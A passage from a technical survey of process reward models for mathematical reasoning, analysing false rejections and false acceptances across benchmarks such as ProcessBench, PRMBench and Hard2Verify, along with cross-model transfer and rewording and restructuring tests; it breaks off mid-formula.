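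| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.7% | 1.8% | 94% | 85.5% |
| PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K | 0.9% | 1.5% | 92% | 87.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | 1.7% | 3.8% | 86% | 71.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 0.2% | 9.2% | 98% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 3.6% | 12.3% | 73% | 31.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 14.9% | 17.9% | 25% | 18.0% |

Length explains most of EurusPRM-Stage2's decline, about 10 of the 51 points for Skywork-PRM-7B, and almost none of RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B's decline. Length would probably matter less without the independence assumption. If false flags cluster in certain solutions, many of the extra flags fall in solutions that the PRM has already rejected, so they cause no further rejections. One weakness of the calculation is that it relies on step counts, and a step in an Olympiad solution may contain more mathematics than a step in a grade-school one.

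A badly placed cut-off could also cause false rejections. Skywork's PRMs output scores, so Zheng and colleagues had to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong. They picked the cut-off with the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it at every difficulty level, which disadvantages these PRMs if valid steps in harder problems tend to score lower. When the researchers chose a separate cut-off for OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B's correct-solution accuracy rose from 31.9% to 48.1%. The original cut-off therefore caused some of the false rejections, but the PRM still rejected more than half of the correct solutions with the new one. A laxer cut-off would accept more of them but lower the F1.

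The new cut-off also raised accuracy on wrong solutions slightly, from 17.9% to 18.9%. A laxer cut-off can only remove flags, but in some solutions the new one removed flags on correct steps that came before the real error, so the error became the first flagged step.

RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B accepted 99.0% of correct GSM8K solutions but 43.1% of correct OlympiadBench ones. A cut-off tuned on GSM8K can't explain this gap, because the researchers used the model's own prediction of whether each step was correct.

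EurusPRM-Stage2 rejected 56% of correct solutions even on grade-school problems, where solutions average five steps and leave little room for unusual mathematics. Its developers derived its step scores from a model trained on labels for whole solutions, so it may be poor at judging single steps. Because it also rejects so many conventional solutions, its low acceptance rate on OlympiadBench is weak evidence that it penalizes unconventional methods.

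### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

A large decline remains for PRMs like Skywork's and RLHFlow's after allowing for length and cut-offs. These models may have rejected correct Olympiad solutions because they couldn't verify the arguments, or because their training data contained few arguments of that kind. ProcessBench can't separate these explanations, because its harder problems also require a wider range of methods.

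The same ambiguity affects a result in the survey *Checking the Checkers*. Without reference answers, a verifier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

The set of models that wrote the solutions also changes with difficulty. ProcessBench uses solutions from all twelve models on GSM8K but excludes four of them at the two hardest levels because they were too weak. If a PRM's scores depend on which model wrote a solution, part of the decline could come from this change.

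The PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K provides some evidence against a simple version of the unfamiliarity explanation. It was trained on one generator's solutions to MATH problems, yet it accepted 87.3% of correct OlympiadBench solutions and 86.3% of correct Omni-MATH solutions, not far below its 90.1% on MATH. Qwen and Llama models wrote all of these solutions, so new problem sources and new writers don't necessarily cause widespread rejection of correct work. However, this PRM started from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, which had presumably seen many Olympiad-style arguments before it was trained to score steps. The comparison also covers unfamiliar problems and writers, so it provides little evidence about rare methods for familiar problems.

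### Wrong steps that get high scores

Accepting wrong steps looks like a bigger problem for most PRMs than rejecting correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 85.5% of correct solutions but located the first error in 55.7% of wrong ones. The figures were 87.3% and 35.7% for the PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K, and they were 71.1% and 15.0% for Math-Shepherd. Of the six PRMs in the tables, only EurusPRM-Stage2 did better on wrong solutions (25.7%) than on correct ones (18.0%).

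These pairs of figures aren't fully comparable, because a PRM can also fail on a wrong solution by rejecting a correct step before the first error. If the first error is in the fourth step, then at the rates in the second table, Skywork-PRM-7B would flag one of the three earlier steps about a third of the time, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B about 5% of the time. Most of the Qwen model's failures on wrong solutions must therefore be missed errors, but a sizeable share of Skywork's may be rejections of correct steps.

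Wrong steps are especially easy to miss when the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 161 OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench that reach the right answer through a flawed step. Skywork-PRM-7B located the error in 14.3% of them, the PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K in 31.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 48.4%.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct comparison because it scores every step. It used GPT-4o to rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that they contained particular kinds of error, producing 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Among the PRMs tested, ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of wrong ones, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted 95.0% and flagged 13.0%. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 30.1% of correct steps but flagged 79.7% of wrong ones. However, its overall score in that comparison is 36.2, against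 65.1 in the paper's main results, so the low acceptance rate may reflect a different cut-off.

PRMBench somewhat overstates how often PRMs accept bad mathematics, because about a quarter of its cases test for redundant or circular steps. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness, so a PRM that accepts one fails their test without accepting a false statement.

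PRMBench also includes 165 cases that test PRMs on alternative correct solutions, which were written by the reasoning model QwQ for the same problems and filtered for correctness. PRMs scored between 86.1 and 99.8 out of 100 on these cases, much higher than on the cases with errors. This suggests that PRMs accept most steps of an alternative solution, although the alternative solutions may not use different methods. The scores are based on individual steps, and the solutions average 14 steps, so a PRM with a high score could still reject many of the solutions.

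Whether false acceptances outnumber false rejections depends on what share of steps are wrong. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B wrongly rejected about 4.6% of correct steps and accepted 69.3% of wrong ones. Cases averaged about 11 correct steps and 2 wrong ones, so it made nearly three times as many false acceptances as false rejections. The same error rates would have produced more false rejections if fewer than one step in 16 had been wrong, and a strong policy on easy problems might well make mistakes that rarely.

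### Overcredit bias

Agrawal and colleagues call the tendency to score plausible but wrong steps highly "overcredit bias", and attribute it to both the data and the training loss. Only 14.2% of the complete solutions in PRM800K are correct, but about 73% of the steps are, because a wrong solution usually contains many sound steps before its first mistake. The standard cross-entropy loss treats each step separately. When a PRM can't separate the correct steps from the incorrect ones in some group, the score that minimizes its expected loss is the share of that group that is correct in the data. With no information about a step, that score is about 0.73, so a 50% threshold would accept the step.

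Neural networks don't reliably fall back on the average on unfamiliar input, so this reasoning doesn't establish that a PRM will give a high score by default to a step unlike anything in its training data. Critics of PRMs fear the opposite, and an unusual step may also share features with known errors. In the running example, rewriting x + 1/x as (√x − 1/√x)² + 2 could resemble the unexplained leaps that PRM800K's labellers had to mark as bad.

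Their remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM to compare steps. Each training example contains a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same partial solution, with scores r⁺ and r⁻. The loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), falls as r⁺ rises relative to r⁻, whatever their absolute level. Training starts with pairs whose scores are far apart and moves on to closer ones. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, down from 69.3%.

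The downside was more false rejections. On PRMBench, the share of correct steps that the PRM rejected rose from under 5% to 12.7%. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, accuracy on correct solutions fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, so false rejections of whole solutions nearly doubled. Accuracy on wrong solutions rose only from 54.6% to 58.5%, and F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. Agrawal and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they consider false acceptances more harmful.

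Some of the new rejections may come from PRISM's negative examples, which include correct steps taken from later in the same solution. But a model trained on these examples with the ordinary loss wrongly rejected only 6.0% of correct PRMBench steps, and one trained with the comparison loss but without the examples rejected 7.2%, so the larger rise seems to require both the examples and the comparison loss. Because the comparison loss doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores, a different cut-off might recover some of the lost accuracy on correct solutions. On PRMBench, at least, PRISM offered a better trade-off than the original model across a range of cut-offs.

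Results on newer, harder problems also point towards false acceptance, where a verifier marks a wrong step as correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. When general language models were prompted to verify the steps, the weaker ones marked nearly all of them as correct.

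PRMs also performed poorly. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B imply that it accepted about 87% of correct steps and flagged about 28% of wrong ones. If the two figures were swapped, it would have rejected almost every complete solution, which its scores for whole solutions rule out. The 28% may slightly understate how well it detects errors, because the annotators marked any step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong, even if its own reasoning was valid. If the false flags were independent, the PRM would reject roughly 70% of correct solutions with about nine steps, even though it misses most wrong steps.

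Other verifiers don't all lean towards acceptance either. *Checking the Checkers* finds that most model-based verifiers do, but cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Correct solutions that ProcessBench may leave out

ProcessBench's annotators only had to find errors, not solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which made them slower and less reliable. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which PRM800K's labellers did not have, but still told them to check each presented solution step by step. A reference makes it easy to confirm a solution that follows the same route, but helps less with one that takes a different route. Some valid but unconventional solutions may therefore have been labelled as wrong, in which case a PRM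 would score higher on the benchmark by rejecting them.

Other correct solutions may be missing from the dataset altogether. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators couldn't agree, which implies that roughly 1,450 are missing. They acknowledge that these may include especially challenging problems. Annotators are likely to disagree about a valid argument that experts find hard to follow, and a PRM might wrongly reject the same kind of argument. If 50 correct OlympiadBench solutions were discarded for this reason and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would have rejected them all, its accuracy on correct solutions would be about 75% instead of 85.5%. No one knows the real number, and many of the discarded solutions were probably wrong, since annotators disagreed much more often about wrong solutions than about correct ones among those that remained.

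The researchers also standardized the layout by removing each solution's line breaks and having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide the text into steps again, so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. This made the annotators' task more consistent. It could also lower the rate of false rejections by removing odd layouts that a PRM might have penalized, or raise it by producing steps longer or shorter than those a particular PRM was trained on.

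The main limitation for studying unconventional steps is that ProcessBench does not record which method a solution uses or how common that method is. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 85.5% of the 339 correct OlympiadBench solutions and rejected about 49. If 17 of those solutions used a rare method, the PRM could have rejected all 17 or none of them and still had the same acceptance rate.

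## Scoring solutions written by other models

Researchers can record which model wrote a solution more easily than which method it uses, so they often study unfamiliar solutions by using ones from a different model. But solutions from different models also differ in length and accuracy, so a PRM that does worse on a new model's solutions isn't necessarily penalizing their methods.

### Step shift and question shift

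In *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Zheng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the inputs a PRM scores can differ from its training data. In question shift, the problems change, for instance from school exercises to Olympiad questions. In step shift, the solutions to a given problem change because a model of another family or size wrote them.

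Zhu and colleagues illustrate step shift with one example. The task is to find the largest of five different numbers whose pairwise sums are 101 through 109 and 111. GPT-4o analyses the sums and calculates, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters sets up equations, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion tries cases and gets the answer wrong. The example shows that models solve problems differently, but not that a PRM scores one valid approach lower than another. Their test set, ProcessBench, contains solutions from twelve models, but they report results by difficulty and not by source model.

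Their remedy, RetrievalPRM, gives the PRM worked examples for reference. In the first stage, a text-embedding model turns each problem into a vector, and the system finds the stored problems whose vectors point in the most similar direction to the new problem's. It adds the closest ones to the PRM's prompt, along with solutions whose steps are labeled for correctness. In the second stage, it searches the solutions to a larger set of similar problems for steps that resemble the one being judged. Restricting this search to similar problems helps avoid false matches, such as matching a step that uses p for a prime number with one that uses p for a probability. The prompt also tells the PRM to ignore unhelpful examples.

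For the step x + 1/x = (√x − 1/√x)² + 2, the system might find another completed square that a labeller had marked correct. But the stored solutions come only from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and may not contain one. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that similar text does not always mean similar mathematics.

They trained versions of the PRM with and without each kind of retrieval. The last two columns of the table show each version's average results over the four ProcessBench levels.

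| Examples retrieved | Average F1 | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 78.4% | 48.8% |
| Steps only | 63.0 | 86.3% | 49.7% |
| Questions only | 65.0 | 82.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 65.8 | 72.9% | 60.2% |

Retrieved steps add 3.1 points of F1 on their own, but only 0.8 when the PRM already has similar questions. Some overlap is expected because the similar questions come with worked steps. Still, these scores are weak evidence that step shift is a large problem separate from question shift.

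The full system has the best F1 but accepts the fewest correct solutions at every level of difficulty. On OlympiadBench it accepts 65.2% of them, compared with 68.7% without retrieval. Its F1 is higher only because it locates more errors.

Retrieving steps alone looks more promising for reducing false rejections. On OlympiadBench, it raised acceptance of correct solutions from 68.7% to 82.0%, while the share of errors located barely changed (46.9% to 46.0%). This would be expected if the PRM had rejected valid steps because it lacked similar examples. But when the PRM already had similar questions, adding steps lowered acceptance from 77.3% to 65.2%, so unfamiliarity alone can't easily explain both results.

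Training details may matter more than retrieval here. ProcessBench fine-tuned the same Qwen model on PRM800K, and the resulting PRM accepted 87.3% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. Zhu and colleagues also trained their version without retrieval on PRM800K, but it accepted 68.7%. That gap of almost 19 points is larger than any difference between the four versions on OlympiadBench.

### Labels from one policy, solutions from another

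PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels have a more specific reason to misjudge another model's solutions, since those labels record how often a particular policy succeeds. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this problem from the PRM's own mistakes. Suppose the policy that produced the labels succeeds from a given step with probability q₁, the policy now using the PRM succeeds with probability q₂, and the PRM's score is r. Then

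r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the labelling policy's success. The second is the difference between the two policies' success rates, which remains even if the PRM has learned its labels perfectly. If the labelling policy succeeds from a valid step 10% of the time and a stronger solver succeeds 60% of the time, a perfectly trained PRM gives the step 0.1, which is 0.5 too low for the stronger solver. If the solver is weaker than the labelling policy, the score is too high.

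Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on mathematics problems with images and compared its scores with how often a weaker solver, a 2-billion-parameter model, succeeded in 16 continuations. The scores tended to be too high, especially on a benchmark outside the training data. To correct this, they give more weight to the lower scores in a group of PRMs. That makes sense for a weak solver, but for a strong one it would further lower scores that are already too low.

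An experiment from 2024 covers stronger solvers. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained PRMs on labels from one model and used them to choose among another model's solutions. Their labels were a compromise between soft and hard ones. If a share p of the 16 continuations from a step reach the right answer, the label is

(1/η) ln(1 − p + p·e^η),

where η is a setting that the developer chooses. A step with one success in 16 gets a soft label of 0.06 and a hard label of 1. The formula gives 0.17 when η is 2 and 0.72 when η is 10, the two values used in the main experiments. It therefore gives more credit than a soft label to steps that the labelling policy can rarely finish from, but a step with no successes still gets 0.

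The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems. The last column is the gain from the PRM's selection as a share of the problems that a single attempt gets wrong.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Model that produced the labels | One attempt | PRM's choice among 64 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same model | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same model | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
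| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

The PRMs still helped with solutions from other models, though less than with solutions from the model that produced their labels. For OpenMath2, nearly all the benefit came from the first eight of 64 candidates. An outcome reward model transferred worse. When it chose among 64 DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solutions to each GSM8K problem, its choice was correct 88.1% of the time, about as often as a single attempt.

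Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the PRM gives low scores to steps from which the weaker model usually failed, even when the stronger model could succeed. This fits the equation above, but they did not examine the scores of individual steps to test it. The problems that a stronger model still gets wrong are also harder, so all 64 candidates may be wrong more often. If the PRM was underrating hard but valid steps, labels that give those steps more credit should have helped the stronger solver most, but their advantage over soft labels at 64 candidates was 1.6 points for both DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and the Mistral model that had produced the labels.

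### One PRM, six source models

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B score partial solutions from six models and compared each score with how often the model that wrote the solution went on to reach the right answer. For each model, they report the mean squared error and the part of it that comes from scores that were too high. Subtracting that part from the total leaves the error from scores that were too low.

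| Source model | MATH: too high | MATH: too low | AIME: too high | AIME: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.223 | 0.019 | 0.192 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.177 | 0.027 | 0.223 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.131 | 0.024 | 0.322 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.085 | 0.016 | 0.282 | 0.007 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.371 | 0.013 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.402 | 0.013 |

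Overestimates account for most of the error for every source model, but underestimates are a bigger problem for the two R1 models, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces. On the MATH problems, the error from underestimates is more than two and a half times as large for these models as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Higher success rates would leave more room for underestimates, but they don't explain the difference, because the R1 models solved fewer of these problems in one attempt (67.3% and 75.6%, against 79.9% for the Qwen model).

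These figures still don't measure false rejection, because the scores are compared with the chance of success, not with the step's validity. R1-style models often correct their own mistakes, so a low score that correctly marks a step as wrong can still count as too low here.

The PRM was nevertheless good at choosing among the R1 models' finished solutions. On the MATH problems, choosing the best of 64 solutions raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy from 67.3% to 82.4% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 75.6% to 86.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the same family as the PRM, rose only from 79.9% to 85.4%. If the PRM were strongly biased against solutions from unfamiliar models, it would probably have helped the R1 models less.

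The R1 models did worse when the PRM scored their solutions before they were finished. In beam search, the PRM scores partial solutions after each step, and only the best ones continue. R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 70.2% on the MATH problems this way, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 86.8%, slightly better than when the PRM scored its finished solutions. On 60 AIME problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 8 with beam search and 16 when the PRM selected from finished solutions. The PRM may be discarding partial solutions that the R1 models would have corrected or completed. Beam search may also work poorly with their long solutions for reasons unrelated to the PRM's scores.

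*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reaches a more negative conclusion, that PRMs generalize poorly across policies and tasks. As the number of attempts grew, the chance that at least one was correct rose considerably, but the accuracy of PRM-guided answers rose only moderately. The PRMs were therefore passing over correct solutions, though they could have been either underrating those solutions or overrating wrong ones. The survey by Zheng and colleagues recommends testing a PRM on solutions from the policy it will guide, which would at least reveal such failures before deployment.

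Step scores from one model family can still be a useful training signal for another. In *HumblePRM* (2026), small Qwen reward models helped train Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from another family, to handle ambiguous images. Its accuracy on them rose from 59.0% to 63.6%, whereas training with an outcome reward model lowered it to 55.4%. However, the task involves judging when to abstain, not mathematical proof, and the experiment doesn't count wrongly rejected steps.

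### Whether verifiers prefer what resembles their own work

A verifier that penalizes unfamiliar solutions might also favour familiar ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, looked for this preference in a PRM trained on mathematics. The PRM worked well on code. Using it to choose among eight programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for each task in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, raised accuracy from 81.1% to 86.0%. With a PRM trained on code, accuracy was 84.2%.

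Chen and colleagues then measured how similar the answers to mathematics problems were to the answers to coding problems. For each answer, they multiplied every weight in a reference model by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, and took the absolute value. The result is a rough estimate of how much each weight matters when the model processes that answer. Two answers count as similar if largely the same weights matter for both.

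The similarity between mathematics and code answers was 26.75 without selection by the PRM. It rose to 29.07 when the PRM selected only the mathematics answers, 29.42 when it selected only the code answers, and 30.95 when it selected both. Chen and colleagues conclude that the PRM tends to select answers with similar reasoning patterns.

The answers that the PRM selected seem to have something in common, though it may not be a style of reasoning. A useful PRM selects more correct answers, and correct answers may resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Length or self-checking could also contribute. In the paper's one worked example, the PRM gives higher scores to a response in which the model reconsiders its reasoning. Comparing the selected answers with randomly chosen correct ones would help separate these explanations. Even then, the measure would not show whether the PRM favors answers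 that resemble its training data, because it only compares the answers with one another.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how resemblance between solver and verifier affects verification. Its verifiers were general language models prompted to judge whole solutions, not PRMs. The full study covers 37 models and nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions when the solutions came from themselves or their own model family. Verification was most useful when the solver and verifier came from different families.

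For the similarity test, Lu and colleagues used 12 models, which gave 24 pairs of different models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. They converted each model's solutions into vectors that represent the text, then averaged the similarity between the solver's and the verifier's vectors across the problems. Both within and across families, the verifier accepted the solver's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more similar.

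Lu and colleagues repeated the test with a second measure of similarity, the average log-probability that the verifier assigns to each token of the solver's text. Most models find Llama's short, conventional solutions easier to predict than the long, backtracking ones from the DeepSeek family, so they subtracted each solver's average across verifiers. Greater similarity again went with more false acceptances. The adjustment isolates how well a particular verifier and solver match, but it also removes differences in how conventional the solvers' texts are. The second test therefore provides little evidence about whether verifiers penalize solutions that most models would find unusual.

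Shared mistakes could produce the same pattern without any preference for a familiar style. If two models both conclude that x + 1/x has no minimum for positive x, they will write similar wrong solutions, and each will score the other's as correct. A dissimilar verifier is useful in that case because it makes different mistakes.

It is less clear whether similarity also reduces false rejections. Lu and colleagues base their conclusions about similarity on false acceptances and a measure called verifier gain, and draw none about false rejections. They do find that larger verifiers consistently make fewer false rejections, which suggests that capability matters.

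Verifier gain is a poor guide to false rejections. It is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's own accuracy, and it assumes that the solver can keep trying until the verifier accepts something. If a solver has accuracy a, and the verifier accepts a share C of its correct solutions and a share W of its wrong ones, then

gain = aC / (aC + (1 − a)W) − a.

Suppose the solver is right half the time. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones has a gain of 33 percentage points. One that accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones has a higher gain, 41 points. Lu and colleagues advise choosing a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver, because this increases the gain. But a developer who follows the advice could end up rejecting more correct solutions and would not be able to tell from the gain alone.

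## Tests that rewrite a solution without changing its correctness

Researchers can separate the effects of wording, length and method by changing one feature of a solution and having a PRM score both versions. If the mathematics stays the same, a lower score for the new version is a penalty for the changed feature.

### Wording

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran this test on solutions from ProcessBench. GPT-4o edited them in eight ways, four of which don't change the mathematics. For example, one rewrite turned "Compute the sum of the first three terms" into "Add the initial three numbers together". The other four change the question or add an unsupported assumption to the reasoning. The table gives the average change in the solution's score, with the standard deviation in brackets. This score is the lowest step score for the Qwen model and the last step's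 score for Skywork's.

| Edit | Still a correct solution? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps rephrased | Yes | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Words added | Yes | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Words removed | Yes | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Clauses reordered within a step | Yes | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Numbers in the question changed | No | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
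| Unsupported assumption added | No | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question swapped for another | No | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Question removed | Unclear | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The harmless edits changed most scores by less than 0.1. Given the standard deviations, Chebyshev's inequality implies that fewer than 1% of the rephrased solutions can have gained or lost half a point from the Qwen model, and fewer than 2% from Skywork's. Yet Skywork's PRM rejects more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench. If it rejected them because of their phrasing, rephrasing should have raised many of their scores.

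The original scores had room to fall on average, even though the averages include wrong solutions, whose scores may already be too low to fall. When the numbers in the question changed, the Qwen model's scores fell by 0.85 on average, so its original scores in that test must have averaged at least 0.85. By the same reasoning, Skywork's averaged at least 0.45.

The checking procedure is a bigger weakness. GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and judged whether they were equivalent to the originals. The researchers then manually inspected the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5 and discarded any with confounding factors. This is a sensible way to catch bad rewrites, but it gives the closest scrutiny to the pairs that count against the result.

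GPT-4o's phrasing is also likely to be fairly conventional. The experiment is direct evidence that these two PRMs don't penalize rephrasing in itself, but it is weaker evidence about rare phrasing, such as "the curve is momentarily flat where x equals 1". The experiment also used ordinary solutions, whereas rephrasing did lower the scores of solutions from a policy that had trained on a smaller Skywork PRM's scores.

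Formatting may matter more than wording, at least for reward models that score a whole response. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that in the mathematics problems of a popular benchmark, the better response always puts its final answer in a box and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, the share of pairs that a reward model ranked correctly could drop from over 95% to 73%. Paraphrasing had less effect. It lowered the accuracy of a reward model they had trained by 4.9 percentage points on coding and arithmetic, while their other edits lowered it by 21.9 points on average.

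Wu and colleagues then trained a model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On the same tasks, the average loss across all edits fell from 20.7 to 15.8 points, although the loss from paraphrasing itself rose slightly, to 5.5. The experiment shows how a reward model can rely on a feature that merely accompanies good answers in its data. We don't yet know whether PRMs do the same with layout, because the edits by Tiwari and colleagues didn't target it.

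Tiwari and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the edits that do introduce faults: PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. This fits Skywork's PRM, which lowered scores by only 0.15 on average for an unsupported assumption. It does not fit the Qwen model well, which lowered scores by 0.78 for the same fault and 0.85 for changed numbers. However, the Qwen model still gave high scores to many solutions with an added assumption. In the paper's example, the solution to a problem about remainders assumes that a and b are both greater than 20.

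The results for swapped questions are unreliable. According to the paper's text and one of its plots, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 while the Qwen model's hardly changed. But according to the averages in the table, the Qwen model's scores changed more than Skywork's. These results are hard to reconcile, so it's unclear which PRM is better at detecting that a solution answers a different question.

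### The question and the reasoning

If PRMs don't react much to wording, their scores must depend on something else. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for it by removing or altering parts of the input. They tested Skywork's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter PRMs and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models from RLHFlow, a PRM and an outcome reward model. Most of their edits do not preserve correctness, but the results help to show what the scores depend on.

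The next table shows how well two of the PRMs chose among candidate solutions when given only part of the input. Each figure is the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Skywork's PRM chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and RLHFlow's chose among eight from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the PRM saw | Skywork-PRM-7B | RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B |
|---|---|---|
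| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.5% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with another question | 64.7% | 23.2% |
| *No PRM, one attempt* | *64.4%* | *24.8%* |

Without the question, Skywork's PRM was almost as useful as with it, and RLHFlow's PRM kept about three quarters of its benefit. Giving the PRMs the wrong question did far more harm than giving them none, and selecting with RLHFlow's PRM was then worse than selecting at random.

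Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern in individual scores from the smallest Skywork PRM. Removing the question changed scores least. Changing the question's numbers changed them more, especially on grade-school problems, and so did deleting every step but the final answer. These measurements are absolute differences, so they don't show whether a score rose or fell.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, without understanding how it follows from the question. The evidence is better for the claim about consistency than for the claim about understanding. A solution usually repeats the important facts of the problem, so a competent mathematician could also judge most solutions without seeing the question. Reward models should also give lower scores after the numbers change, because the solution no longer answers the question.

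An unusual but valid method should score well if a PRM measures consistency by whether each line follows from the one before, but badly if the score depends on resemblance to familiar solutions. Xu and colleagues suspect that it depends on resemblance, and they worry about how reward models will cope with unfamiliar solution structures. Their edits can't show which kind of consistency a PRM measures, because deleting half of a proof breaks its logic as well as its familiar shape.

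### Added steps and changed order

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed the structure of solutions while trying to keep them valid. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 5,000 solutions to 1,000 problems and inserted an error into half of them. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained, and the researchers made three edits to them:

- They added steps that restate earlier ones, with openings like "Let me restate what we have so far".
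- They reordered steps that don't depend on one another. If a solution works out a = 2 · 3 and then b = 5 − 1, for instance, it can work out b first.
- They put phrases like "clearly" or "by definition" in front of steps.

Each solution's score was the mean of its step scores. The table shows the correlation between this score and correctness before any edit, how much of that correlation each of two edits removed, and the share of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth of its original value.

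| Model | Correlation before | Lost with added steps | Lost with new order | Scores raised by added steps | Scores raised by new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

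Confident phrases had little effect, which agrees with the rewording results. They lowered no model's correlation with correctness by more than 0.020. The structural edits had larger effects, except on RLHFlow's PRM, whose scores already had little correlation with correctness. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompted as a critic, none of the edits lowered the correlation by more than 0.014.

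These figures do not show false rejections. A higher score is the opposite of a rejection, and there is no matching count of scores that fell. Correlation can drop because correct solutions score lower or because wrong ones score higher. For Math-Shepherd, a plot of the scores before and after reordering suggests that the damage was mainly false acceptance, since the scores of wrong solutions drifted upwards while those of correct solutions hardly moved.

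Added steps are a more likely source of unfair penalties. They lowered Math-Shepherd's scores by 0.027 on average, even though 22.4% of solutions gained more than a tenth, so losses on other solutions must have outweighed those gains. Math-Shepherd may have marked down some correct solutions for repetition. Shihab and colleagues don't give separate averages for correct and wrong solutions, so the size of this penalty is unknown.

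The use of the mean explains part of the inflation. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of r′, the solution's score changes by

m(r′ − r)/(k + m),

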